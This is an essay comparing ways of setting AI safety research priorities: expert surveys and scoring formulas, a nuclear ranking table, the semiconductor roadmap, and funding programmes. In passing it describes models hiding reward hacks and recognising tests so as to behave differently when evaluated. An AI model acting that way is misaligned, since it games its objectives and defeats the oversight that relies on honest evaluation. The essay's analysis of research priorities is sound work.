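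Respondents rated importance on the assumption that someone would implement the solutions, so an area could score well even if no company was likely to use the results. Of the four steps from a question to a product, the promise score covers the research and perhaps the development of a workable method, but not adoption. Respondents also didn't rate how much work was already under way. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that testing for dangerous capabilities is "undercapitalized", but the survey evidence for this is thin. Only five of the 31 respondents who favoured such approaches wrote that a lack of funding for top talent was the main obstacle.

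Finally, the $10 million limit counts against slow or expensive research. Access control had one of the highest importance scores in the survey but ranked 44th. O'Brien and colleagues therefore list separately the areas with the largest gap between importance and tractability, many of them in security engineering, and recommend larger and longer programmes for them. That is sensible, but the promise score alone is still a poor guide for a government with a billion dollars to spend.

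### Agreeing on a text

Nobody scored the research questions at the Singapore conferences. For the April 2025 meeting, a planning committee of eight, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song, prepared a consultation draft. The draft drew mainly on the International AI Safety Report (a scientific review chaired by Bengio and backed by 33 governments) and on more than a dozen earlier agendas and frameworks from bodies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Every participant received the draft. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the writers revised it several times until they thought it reflected broad consensus.

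The second conference, on 18 and 19 May 2026, followed much the same procedure but started from the 2025 text. The steering committee had grown to 14 and included Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Over 100 people again attended.

In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which helped to organise the process, describe the 2025 result as the participants' "shared priorities" and as a research roadmap. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that the 2025 text does not try to rank research directions. It excludes some topics, such as policy research and narrow AI systems, because they are outside its scope, not because the participants thought them less urgent.

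The drafting process makes an unranked list likely. The *Singapore Consensus* tried to include topics that researchers in academia, industry and civil society suggested. Other participants can easily accept one more topic, but ranking is harder because somebody would have to agree that their own subject should wait. The typical failure of a consensus conference is therefore a list that grows with each round of comments and doesn't help a funder choose between two items.

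The 2026 update comes closer to setting priorities. It names three lines of research as critical because of events in the previous year: preventing and withstanding misuse, making open-weight models safer, and testing and controlling systems that undermine oversight. Its guide for policymakers lists the four to six most urgent research topics in each of seven policy areas, about 35 in total. The guide does not compare, for example, screening DNA orders with keeping a model's written reasoning honest, or indicate which a government should fund if it can afford only one.

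Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the Consensus contains only what nobody opposed. Each text's description of the process mentions no votes or rejected proposals, so readers cannot distinguish an item that most participants thought vital from one they merely tolerated. A minority report of the kind Motorola required would have helped.

The list still has some value. Researchers from American and Chinese universities, competing AI companies and several governments helped write it, so its items are hard to dismiss as one company's interests. However, the contributors to the 2025 text did not speak for their employers.

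### Scoring importance and cost

In *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues also relied on a meeting of experts, but they had the experts choose among possible projects. Their subject is narrower and includes protecting AI models from theft, containing AI agents, and using AI to defend other software. They drew up 60 possible projects from five interviews. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then met to suggest more. After the researchers merged duplicates, 68 projects remained.

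The participants rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other specialists rated the effort it would take, counting organisational complexity and the need for coordination as well as money. Two researchers searched public sources for existing work on each project, ignoring anything too small to make substantial progress. Gekker and colleagues combined the results as follows:

Cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

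The last factor is a rough estimate of a project's counterfactual impact. A new project gets full credit for a problem's importance if nobody else is working on it, and a quarter of the credit if three groups already are. This accounts for other groups' work, which the IAPS survey ignored, but it assumes that every group contributes equally and misses confidential work at companies and in government.

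Before averaging the importance ratings, Gekker and colleagues converted the five-point scale to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, because they thought these numbers better reflected the wording of the scoring guide. A 5 therefore counts ten times as much as a 4, and the average mostly depends on how many people gave the top rating. With 14 raters, one person changing a 4 to a 5 raises a project's average by 6.4 points, which is more than the gap between the top-rated project (46.89) and the fifth (41.00). Gekker and colleagues warn that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings.

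Ranking the projects by importance produced a very different list from ranking them by cost-effectiveness. The most cost-effective project was a public collection of AI security tools and guidance, which scored 2.29. Its importance score was 8.75, slightly less than it would have had if everyone had rated it 4. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model and its data while the model is running, ranked fourth in importance with 42.73, but its cost-effectiveness was 0.02. Irregular, the AI security company that led the work with the research institute RAND, acknowledges in its summary, *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out.

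Gekker and colleagues took the top ten projects from each list rather than combining the results into one ranking. They then merged three projects about sharing information and added one to restore the balance, which gave them 18 priorities. The method was selective, since it left out 48 of the 68 projects. Readers can also see why each priority is there, and a small charity and a government can reasonably use different halves of the result.

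The procedure has an obvious conflict of interest, which Gekker and colleagues disclose in detail. Irregular sells security testing and assessment to AI companies and governments, and its staff helped to design the method. Two of the three projects rated most cost-effective were protocols for auditing AI companies and specifications for top-level "red-teaming", in which hired experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. Both could increase demand for Irregular's services. The workshop participants and outside specialists supplied the ratings, and RAND had independent reviewers look specifically for bias, so the conflict does not prove that the scores are wrong. But with a panel this small, I would give more weight to results that other people have reached separately, such as the one for confidential computing, which IAPS's respondents also rated very important (4.57) and considerably less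 tractable (3.43).

### The nuclear ranking table

Nuclear engineers have a procedure with a different aim, called the Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes it as a systematic way to gather information from experts and rank its importance "to meet some decision-making objective". An exercise starts with a specific technical issue and a decision that someone has to make. The usual procedure is roughly this:

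1. The organisers state the issue and the objective, and review the existing literature.
2. They specify a scenario, such as a broken pipe that lets cooling water escape from the reactor. They often divide it into phases, because something that hardly matters in the first minute may be decisive an hour later.
3. They choose a measure of safety for that scenario. For the broken pipe, it could be the highest temperature that the metal tubes around the fuel reach.
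4. A panel of experts lists the physical phenomena that could affect this measure, such as boiling or the flow of steam, and rates how important each one is.
5. The panel rates how well engineers currently understand each phenomenon.

The output is a table that rates every phenomenon by its importance and by how much is known about it. Research goes first to phenomena that are important but poorly understood, since engineers can use what they already know about the well-understood ones and can leave the unimportant ones poorly understood.

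The NRC's panels can be as small as those in AI safety. For an exercise on computer models of fires in nuclear plants, the panel was seven international fire scientists, and Sandia, the laboratory behind the roadmapping procedure, facilitated. Unlike the organisers in AI safety, the NRC knows from the start what the ranking is for. In an exercise on fuel that has spent a long time in a reactor, it wanted to use the importance ratings to screen existing data, planned experiments and computer programs. In another, it was building a risk model of a whole site and did not have the resources to cover every condition a plant might be in during low-power operation or shutdown, so a panel ranked the conditions to decide which to include.

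When the table fails, it is usually because it covers only the scenario and phenomena that somebody thought of. A perfect ranking for a broken pipe may be useless for a fire, and an unlisted phenomenon gets no rating. The importance ratings are still opinions, even if they concern a measurable quantity such as temperature.

In at least one area, nuclear scientists require more than opinions to set priorities. *HPRL* (2020) describes an international list of requests for better nuclear data, the measurements that reactor calculations depend on. A request counts as high priority only if a sensitivity study or an equivalent analysis supports it. A sensitivity study calculates how much an error in the data would change the result that users care about. A well-motivated request without such an analysis goes on a general list.

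AI safety researchers would find this standard hard to meet because they have no accepted model for converting a change in, say, a monitor's reliability into a change in the risk of serious harm. The nearest thing is a safety case that assigns a probability to each claim. The probabilities would be guesses at first, but a developer could still lower them one at a time to see which ones change the overall risk estimate most.

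### The same questions in opposite orders

An invented example makes it easier to see what the rules assume. Suppose that a panel has rated three questions about reward hacking:

| Question | Importance | Tractability | Product | Present knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Has a model stopped hacking its reward, or has it learned to hide the hacks? | 5 | 2 | 10 | Low |
| B. How can developers build graders that are hard to fool? | 4 | 3 | 12 | Medium |
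| C. How can developers test for hacks they have already seen? | 3 | 5 | 15 | High |

Multiplying the ratings, as O'Brien and colleagues did, gives the order C, B, A. The nuclear rule puts A first because it is the most important question and the one people know least about.

The product rule makes sense for a funder who wants the most progress from a fixed sum and can spend it on anything. But it assumes that the ratings are proportional to importance, so that a 5 is worth only a quarter more than a 4. If the panel converts its importance ratings as Gekker and colleagues did, A, B and C score 100, 10 and 1. Multiplying by tractability gives 200, 30 and 5, so A now comes first by the product rule as well, even though nobody on the panel has changed their mind. It is therefore worth asking, before trusting such a ranking, how much more a top rating is supposed to count than the next one down.

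The product rule also assumes that partial progress is useful. This is plausible for C, since a test that catches half of the known hacks is better than none. It is less plausible for A, because a method that usually reveals whether a model is hiding something could give developers false confidence.

The nuclear rule ignores cost. It assumes that someone has to make a decision about a particular system, that the decision depends on answering an important question, and that research can answer it. A regulator deciding whether to approve a reactor is in that position, because a cheap answer to a less important question won't show whether the reactor is safe. An AI company that has promised not to continue a training run without a good safety case would be in a similar position. But if A really has a tractability of 2, a charity with $10 million that follows the rule may spend everything and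 learn very little. It would do better to pay for a small study of whether A can be made easier.

The knowledge column may be the most useful part of the nuclear table for someone who wants to change what companies build. C has a high product score, but people already know most of what they need to answer it. If developers still do not run the tests, the money should go to engineers who will build them into the training process. Neither the promise score nor the cost-effectiveness formula separates questions that need research from those that need adoption. O'Brien and colleagues could have made this distinction by also asking respondents to rate how well researchers already understand each area.

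## Setting targets and dates: the semiconductor roadmap

A funder can use a ranked list of research questions to decide what to pay for first, but not to tell when the answers have to be ready. From 1992 to 2015, chipmakers also set dates. They published tables of what their factories would need to achieve up to 15 years ahead, and revised them every two or three years. We can compare the planned dates with the actual ones and ask whether the plan made any difference.

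### How the roadmap worked

The main target was feature size, the width of the smallest details on a chip. Smaller features let a company fit more components on the same area of silicon, which makes each one cheaper. Spencer and Seidel's *International Technology Roadmaps* describes a 1991 workshop on whether US companies could reach 0.12 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) by 2000, about one generation ahead of forecasts. People in the industry generally thought this was possible but were less sure it would be profitable. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US trade body, then took over the planning. Intel's chairman, Gordon Moore, led the work.

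In November 1992 about 200 people from companies, universities and government met for three days in Irving, Texas. They worked in 11 groups on subjects such as lithography (printing circuit patterns onto silicon), wiring and packaging. Each group had prepared a draft. Joint sessions alternated with separate ones, because the lithography group could not settle its numbers without knowing what the wiring and materials groups could do. All the groups started from one table, which included these rows:

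| | 1992 | 1995 | 1998 | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature size (micrometres) | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Capacity of a memory chip (bits) | 16 million | 64 million | 256 million | 1 billion | 4 billion | 16 billion |
| Processing cost per square centimetre | $4.00 | $3.90 | $3.80 | $3.70 | $3.60 | $3.50 |

The groups turned these figures into requirements for each part of the factory. For example, they allotted lithography 35% of the processing cost, or about $1.37 per square centimetre in 1995. An equipment maker could then judge whether a new lithography machine would be affordable as well as precise enough.

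The association updated the roadmap in 1994 and 1997, and in 1998 it invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join. In total, 839 experts took part in the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001), more than half of them from chipmakers. Under its definition, a target was met when two companies were using the technology in production and others followed within three months. A date in the table was therefore a forecast of when the leading companies would first use a technology. Many other companies adopted it years later.

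The tables used colours to show how ready the industry was. In 2001, a white cell meant manufacturers knew how to reach the value and were already optimising the method. Yellow meant they knew of a method suitable for manufacturing, and red meant they did not. The experts gave examples of possible solutions but endorsed none, because they did not want to discourage other ideas. They also warned readers not to assume that the industry would reach a value merely because it was in the table.

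Nobody was required to meet the targets. Irei explains in *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, a study of the published editions, that the roadmap left execution and most funding decisions to others. It did indicate that companies should pay for work on the next two generations of chips, that all sectors should share the research on the two after that, and that universities, government laboratories and consortia should lead on anything more distant.

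### Planned and actual dates

The 1992 table has five steps, from 0.5 to 0.10 micrometres, which would end in 2007 if each took three years and in 2002 if each took two. The actual dates depend on which chips one counts. Burggraaf's *1999 ITRS* (2000) gives industry-wide dates for the first three steps, and the ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) gives dates for the last two, though the final date was still a projection. Irei lists the months when microprocessors made with each process appeared.

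| Feature size (micrometres) | 1992 plan | If every step took two years | Industry-wide | Microprocessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1995 | 1994 | 1995 | March 1995 |
| 0.25 | 1998 | 1996 | 1997 | January 1998 |
| 0.18 | 2001 | 1998 | 1999 | October 1999 |
| 0.12 (in practice 0.13) | 2004 | 2000 | 2002 | July 2001 |
| 0.10 (in practice 0.09) | 2007 | 2002 | 2004 | May 2004 |

The industry passed the last target about three years early. The first step took the planned three years, and the other four averaged two and a quarter years each. The 0.25-micron step was a year early for one product and on time for the other, so when the acceleration seems to have begun can depend on which product is counted.

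The planners kept expecting the pace to slow. In the 1999 edition, they forecast a return to three-year steps. In 2003, despite evidence of another two-year step, they projected three-year steps to 2018. The roadmap was useful as a list of requirements, but its forecasts of the pace were too cautious for years.

### The red brick wall

In the 1999 edition, the red cells formed an almost solid block beyond 2005, when features were due to reach 100 nanometres. People called this block the "red brick wall". One of the main obstacles was the layer of silicon dioxide that insulates a transistor's gate, the part that switches the current on and off. The layer was becoming so thin that current would leak through it. Burggraaf quotes Paolo Gargini, the Intel director who chaired the roadmap committee, as saying that the industry would have to replace both this layer and the gate material, both of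 which dated from the 1960s.

The 2001 edition said that the industry could hit the wall as early as 2003, because feature sizes were shrinking faster than planned and the industry would need the missing solutions sooner. Robert Doering of Texas Instruments, a US delegate to the roadmap committee, told Design & Reuse that the industry had solved a few of the red problems from 1999. Most remained unsolved, and the committee had given some of them later dates.

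The industry got past 100 nanometres by 2004 without solving everything on the list. Planners had relaxed some requirements, including the thickness of the insulating layer. Researchers had been working on replacement materials since the mid-1990s, and Intel began selling chips that used them in 2007. When a cell was red, therefore, research might solve the problem in time, engineers might find they could loosen the requirement, or the date might slip.

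Memory cells show how a distant warning could help. In 2001 the first red value for cell area was 0.0041 square micrometres, due in 2013. Irei reports that the industry had a known solution by 2007 and had solved the problem by 2013. The 2013 edition gives a slightly larger area, 0.0047, for that year. The next target, 0.0019 in 2016, proved too ambitious. The successor roadmap, published in 2017, gave 2019 as the date for a cell of about that size.

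Heat, the obstacle that did most to change computers, got less attention. Around 2003 and 2004, microprocessors became too hot for clock speeds to keep rising at the old rate, and manufacturers began putting several processors on one chip. The roadmap's planners had known about the underlying problems with current leakage for years, but they did not sharply cut their clock-speed forecasts until 2007.

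### Did the roadmap speed the industry up?

In *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (2009), the economist Kenneth Flamm makes the most detailed case that the roadmap changed the pace of chip innovation. US chipmakers and the Defense Department set up SEMATECH, a research consortium, in 1987. When William Spencer took over in 1992, SEMATECH adopted the goal of cutting the time between chip generations from three years to two. The roadmap was central to this plan because it let chipmakers and their suppliers agree on when each technology had to be ready and put extra research into the "showstoppers", the ones that could delay everything else. The pace then quickened, and Flamm concludes that the roadmap "appears to have succeeded in altering the tempo of innovation".

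Flamm also estimates how much the faster pace contributed to the fall in microprocessor prices in the late 1990s. After adjusting for quality, about half of the fall came from cheaper manufacturing, and between a sixth and a third of that half came from moving to two-year steps. The acceleration therefore explains roughly 8% to 17% of the total fall. Simple arithmetic gives the one-third figure. If each step halves the cost of a transistor, six years of three-year steps give two halvings and six years of two-year steps give three, so the faster pace accounts for one halving in three. Flamm notes that his estimate leaves out some gains in quality.

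This calculation measures the effect of faster steps, whatever caused them. Crediting the roadmap with the fall in prices also requires evidence that it caused the acceleration, and for that Flamm relies mainly on timing and the industry's belief that coordination helped. Flamm was not a detached observer, since he says in a footnote that he had helped devise the government policy that encouraged SEMATECH to admit foreign companies. Spencer, who also gave a favourable account with Seidel, ran the consortium.

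The published dates do not fit Flamm's argument well. He says that the 1997 edition called for two-year intervals to continue, but according to JEITA, the Japanese electronics industry association, that edition put 130 nanometres in 2003, four years after 180 nanometres reached the market. The two-year intervals depended on an extra, smaller step at 150 nanometres, which the planners later removed. If the roadmap sped up the industry, it probably did so by helping suppliers coordinate or by giving companies a date to beat, since the industry usually moved faster than the roadmap projected.

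There are at least four other explanations:

- **Competition.** The National Academies' *Productivity Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* records a discussion in which someone asked Doering why the industry had outrun its roadmap. He answered that the two-year cycle had been "purely competitive", though he allowed that the roadmap might have helped by putting "a stake in the ground" for people to pass. Flamm agrees that competition made a faster pace a logical response.
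- **Demand.** Irei attributes the rapid shrinking of the late 1990s to demand for more processing power, which would have rewarded faster steps with or without a plan.
- **An easy technical step.** Burggraaf writes that the move to a shorter wavelength of light in lithography was relatively easy and fuelled the two-year cycle.
- **Intel's management.** Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular rate, may have been less of a law than a management tool. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of its use at Intel and at Moore's earlier company, Fairchild, Intel could keep to the trend only if other companies developed the materials and equipment it needed. Moore and his associates therefore promoted the law and set up the roadmaps to steer those companies.

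The roadmap could have had a large effect even if the last explanation is correct. But that explanation challenges the idea that the dates came from a neutral consensus, because much of the roadmap's influence might have been Intel's, exerted through the roadmap.

Flamm's price data allow a rough test of whether the roadmap was the main cause of the acceleration. The roadmap covered mainstream silicon chips, so if it was the main cause, prices of products outside its scope should have changed much less. Microprocessor prices fell by 40% a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 62% a year from 1995 to 1999, while the annual fall in memory prices went from 8% to 48%. But prices of simple diodes and similar parts, which the roadmap did not target, went from rising 4% a year to falling 9%, and prices of optoelectronic parts went from rising 3% to falling 10%. These changes of about 13 percentage points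 are as large as the change for ordinary logic chips, which the roadmap did cover. This suggests that something else was pushing prices down across the industry. The comparison is quite imperfect, however, because factories make some of these other parts with the same equipment, and prices also respond to gluts and profit margins.

The strongest evidence that companies acted on the roadmap is that equipment makers followed it even when its date was wrong. The economist David Mowery said in the same discussion that they had timed their move to 300-millimetre silicon wafers by the roadmap, but chipmakers were not ready to buy, and the equipment makers bore the cost of developing machines too early. Had the date been right, their timing would be weaker evidence, because they might have chosen it anyway. In a more successful example, the 1992 workshop concluded that the industry was neglecting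 design, testing and packaging, and SEMATECH's board ordered new work on them in 1993.

The data can roughly separate the contribution of faster manufacturing steps from that of better chip design. The roadmap's effect is harder to isolate from those of SEMATECH's reorganisation, stronger competition, growing demand and easier lithography, and these data cannot do it, because all of these changes arrived within a few years of one another and there is no comparable industry without a roadmap. Irei also finds cause and effect "difficult to demonstrate". It is reasonable to believe that the roadmap changed what some suppliers and funders did, but nobody has shown how many months or years it saved.

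### Why the roadmap ended

The ITRS stopped in 2015. Irei names no single cause, but his history makes it fairly clear that the original plan no longer suited the industry. A new factory cost about $14 billion by then, and only the largest companies could afford to keep up. Others designed chips and paid someone else to make them. Customers wanted radios, sensors and other functions in one small package, and shrinking transistors did little for some of these. Physical limits were also getting closer. For memory cells, the red brick wall was 12 years away in 2001 but only four years away in 2017.

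By 1999, planners had stopped relying on a single number and used four measurements to define a generation, because the gates in microprocessors were shrinking faster than the wiring in memory chips. Companies later sold processes under names such as "22-nanometre" that did not match any one width on the chip. Doering had said that what mattered commercially was to bring out "something that is a new technology generation" every two years. The measure had become a target and, as Goodhart's law predicts, was no longer a reliable measure.

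The engineering association IEEE publishes the ITRS's successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems. It began as a revision of the ITRS with a broader agenda, and its first report appeared in 2017. It still contains dated targets, including memory cell sizes up to 2033, but making components smaller is now only part of its subject.

### A measure everyone accepts

The chip roadmap had three advantages for most of its history: a shared measure of progress, suppliers who depended on one another, and companies that profited from keeping pace. AI safety mostly lacks these advantages, and a shared measure is probably the hardest to acquire.

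Feature size was easy to check, and planners could calculate many other requirements from it. Under the scaling rules that Robert Dennard published in 1974, shrinking every dimension by about 30% doubles the number of transistors in a given area and makes each one faster. In the 2001 edition, if planners brought a main target forward by a year, every requirement tied to it moved forward too unless a working group objected. Nobody can calculate requirements this way for AI safety. If a company decided to halve the risk of serious harm from its agents by 2028, its engineers could not calculate how many more attacks their monitors would have to catch.

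Benchmark scores are the obvious substitute, but they may not measure safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used general tests to give each of dozens of language models a single capability score, then checked how closely results on each safety benchmark followed that score. Many followed it closely, including results on popular tests of truthfulness and moral judgement, so a developer could improve them just by training a more capable model. On some other benchmarks, more capable models did worse because they had more of the knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

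The correlation makes the benchmark a poor target for a roadmap. If the goal were 90% on a truthfulness test by a certain year, ordinary progress in AI might achieve it without any safety research, and the roadmap would appear to have worked. The benchmark still has some value, since a model that knows more may make fewer false statements, and the correlation comes from models that are now old.

Another difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas the width of a wire on a chip doesn't depend on whether anyone is measuring it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. Because of this risk, OpenAI's 2026 training guidelines include tracking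 how often models recognise tests. Even accurate scores would be hard to combine. When OpenAI reported that a training method improved 44 of 53 benchmarks, there was no agreed way to decide whether the gains outweighed the other nine results.

Narrow measures are more promising. Engineers can test how long a skilled team takes to get past a particular safeguard, and a company can set a date for improving the result, as Anthropic has done for attacks on its own safeguards. Such a date commits one team to one task, but it does not give the rest of the field a target for how safe the whole system should be by then.

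An AI safety agenda could borrow the semiconductor roadmap's colours more easily than its dates. It could mark whether each problem has a method in routine use, one that works only in experiments, or no known method. It could tie each deadline to the capability that makes the method necessary, such as agents that work for a week without supervision, instead of to a year. If that capability arrived early, as small transistors did, the deadline would too.

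### Suppliers who have to deliver together

A new lithography machine is useless without matching light-sensitive chemicals, masks and measuring instruments. Different companies make these, so each supplier needs to know when the others will be ready. George Scalise of the Semiconductor Industry Association said that moving to larger wafers was too expensive for any chipmaker to manage alone. A shared date helped these companies coordinate, even if it was sometimes wrong.

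Much AI safety work does not have this structure. A frontier developer can train a model, build a monitor for it and deploy both without waiting for an outside supplier, so an industry-wide date adds little. Security hardware is an exception. Confidential computing, which experts in both exercises ranked high in importance, needs chipmakers to build the hardware, cloud companies to install it and AI developers to adapt their software. If one of them is two years late, the others have spent their money too early. A roadmap with dates could help here much as it did for chips.

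Companies that coordinate also have to consider competition law. Flamm points out that a US law from the 1980s gives registered research consortia limited protection from antitrust claims, and he thinks this helped the chip roadmap flourish. AI companies could seek similar protection for joint safety research, but an agreement among competitors to delay their products would be much harder to defend.

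### Profit from keeping pace

The roadmap needed no penalties for missed dates, because a chipmaker that fell a generation behind had slower and more expensive products to sell. Suppliers also knew that someone would probably buy the new equipment.

The same incentive made it very hard for companies to slow down. Flamm describes repeated calls to return to three-year steps because research and factories had become so expensive, and the planners put the slower pace in their tables. But a company that slowed down alone risked losing sales to its rivals, and it would gain no advantage over them if they all slowed down together, so for years companies did not slow down. The roadmap's dates had little effect when following them was against companies' individual interests.

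Developers have a commercial incentive to do some safety work. Business customers have good reason to avoid an agent that deletes their files, and a developer whose model is stolen loses a valuable asset. A roadmap for this work could rely on ordinary competition. Research on whether a model hides its reward hacking is less likely to win customers, who may never see the difference, and a bad result could delay a release while competitors go ahead. A published date for that kind of research will probably have little effect unless a regulator, a major customer or the company's own rules impose consequences for missing it.

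## Funding an agenda, and what researchers then worked on

A research funder can enforce an agenda without help from a regulator by paying for the proposals that fit, refusing the others, and ending payments when a project stalls. Schmidt Sciences, an American nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have both published agendas and offered funding for work on them. Most of that funding is too recent to have affected published research. Counts of earlier papers show that researchers often studied topics other than the ones agenda writers and specialists thought most urgent.

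### Schmidt Sciences

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt founded Schmidt Sciences in 2024. In *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), the organization announced 27 projects on testing and evaluating large language models, with average funding of about $370,000.

The 2026 agenda, Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, is broader. Its first aim is to explain and forecast why models learn goals that their developers did not intend. The second is to develop measurements and remedies that still work when conditions change. The third is to oversee systems that outperform their supervisors, and to deal with the risks of many AI agents interacting. These aims cover more than 30 groups of questions. One group is about reward hacking, which the agenda calls "specification gaming", and includes the questions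 of when models exploit flaws in their training objectives and how to distinguish this from confusion.

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a model has stopped hacking its reward or has learned to hide the hacks. Its proposal would go through five stages:

1. Schmidt Sciences issued a call for proposals with a deadline of 17 May 2026. It offered up to $1 million in one tier and from $1 million to $5 million or more in the other, for one to three years. The team does not have to answer a listed question word for word, but it has to advance the scientific objective behind it.
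2. The funder checks eligibility. A university or nonprofit must lead the project, and a company can only be a partner. Overheads cannot exceed 10%, and research that advocates particular legislation is out of scope.
3. Staff and outside reviewers judge the proposal on its fit with the agenda, rigour, potential impact, feasibility, team and cost.
4. A successful team gets its money one year at a time. Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that the funder prefers to make gifts by simple letter, because these involve less paperwork than grants.
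5. The team reports every year on its progress and spending. The next year's money depends on how well it is meeting the goals in its own proposal.

The agenda therefore has most of its influence at the third stage. Once a team wins funding, the funder judges the team's work against what it promised, and a project can meet that standard without settling any question on the agenda.

The influence could be considerable at that third stage. According to Schmidt Sciences, one common reason proposals fail is that they offer tools or benchmarks "without a credible validity argument". A team proposing another test for reward hacking would have to argue that a good score predicts good behaviour in real use. Many existing safety benchmarks might not meet that standard, given how closely some of them track general capability. Applicants also have to say what everyone would learn if the project failed.

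The call does not divide the money between the three aims or state a total. Two narrower calls in 2026 suggest where Schmidt Sciences wanted extra work. Tel Aviv University's *Request for Proposals* advertises a pilot programme on detecting and reducing deception by AI models, offering $300,000 to $1 million per project. Schmidt Sciences also manages the joint call in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, which offers up to $1 million.

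Decisions on the main call were due in summer 2026. On 28 October, Schmidt Sciences' news page listed new fellowships and a $10 million humanities award, but no winners from this call. The page has only a dozen items, so the absence of winners is weak evidence of a delay.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a coalition of governments, companies and charities. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two challenges, which are to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and to design systems that do not try. The agenda then groups its questions by academic discipline. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* reproduces the list, which runs from information theory and cryptography through economics, learning theory and cognitive science to more experimental subjects such as interpretability, the study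 of how models work internally.

This arrangement helps an economist or a cryptographer find a problem that suits them, but it does not rank the problems. UK AISI warns that some areas have more detail only because its staff and collaborators have worked on them more. At the launch, it also said it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the field underrated. MIRI had used a similar criterion in 2014 when it looked for uncrowded topics.

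UK AISI's *How to apply* describes a two-stage competition. Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest, which reviewers judged on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team. Each shortlisted team then had four weeks to develop a full proposal with a "research sponsor" from the programme, and a panel independent of the sponsors assessed the proposals. The timetable gave reviewers one week for the first stage, from 10 to 17 September 2025, so they had to screen more than 800 applications in that time if UK AISI kept to it.

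UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Of these applications, 101 reached the second stage and 60, or about 7%, won grants. The coalition had £27 million by then, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Divided equally, the £27 million would be about £450,000 per project, but individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest charitable funder, gave around $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024.

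UK AISI describes three of the projects to illustrate their range:

- LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. One of their questions is how a designer could influence a system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets.
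- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training algorithm whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution. They also want to know whether this predictability would let developers steer training towards safer models.

All three are far from being used in products. Silverstein and Ganguli's method has to work at a meaningful scale, give developers some control over the result, and then compete with the algorithms AI companies already use.

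UK AISI supervises its projects more closely than Schmidt Sciences does. It normally pays monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones, and checks a final report against the agreed outcomes. This supervision makes a stalled project easier to notice, but a small team without savings may struggle to pay salaries when funding arrives in arrears. Each member of the coalition may apply its own criteria and conditions. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reports that a Canadian programme funded two of its researchers' projects.

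None of these reports will show whether the research would have happened without the grants. The 41 finalists who were not funded provide a rough comparison. If most of them found other money and did the work they had proposed, the grants probably changed less than a list of 60 projects suggests. The comparison would somewhat overstate the programme's effect, because the panel presumably chose the stronger teams. The effect may be largest for researchers like Bergemann and Morris, who could easily have applied their tools to something other than AI.

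When UK AISI announced the grants, it said that applications would reopen for a second round in summer 2026. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme that year as unlikely, without giving a reason, although the institute still expected to offer other academic grants. The list of priorities remained online, but a researcher who had spent the spring preparing a proposal would have found no second round to apply to. This is a good reason for funders to publish the dates and budgets of later rounds along with their research questions.

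### What conference papers study

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, examined 69,290 papers that ten major conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. An AI model read each title and abstract to find papers mainly about safety or ethics. A second, more detailed reading by the model removed those in which safety was only a minor topic, leaving 2,182. Silva and Oduro mainly argue that the field's definition of safety leaves out harm to Black people. Only eight of the safety papers mention race, and none name Black communities.

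The study is also useful for comparing research with agendas, because Silva and Oduro adapted its safety categories from two of them, the 2025 *Singapore Consensus* and a list of research directions from Anthropic. Each paper has one main subject. These are some of the largest and smallest categories:

| Main subject | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
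| Red-teaming | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% |
| Agent foundations | 37 | 1.7% |
| Monitoring | 18 | 0.8% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Auditing and third-party evaluation | 13 | 0.6% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control | 2 | 0.1% |
| Biorisk | 1 | under 0.1% |

The top three subjects account for 72% of the papers. The methods are even more uniform, with almost 94% of safety papers relying on automated metrics. Over six years, 0.8% of safety papers (roughly 17) drew on deployed systems and 0.4% (roughly 9) audited a system. The corresponding shares for ethics papers are higher, at 4.8% and 4.9%.

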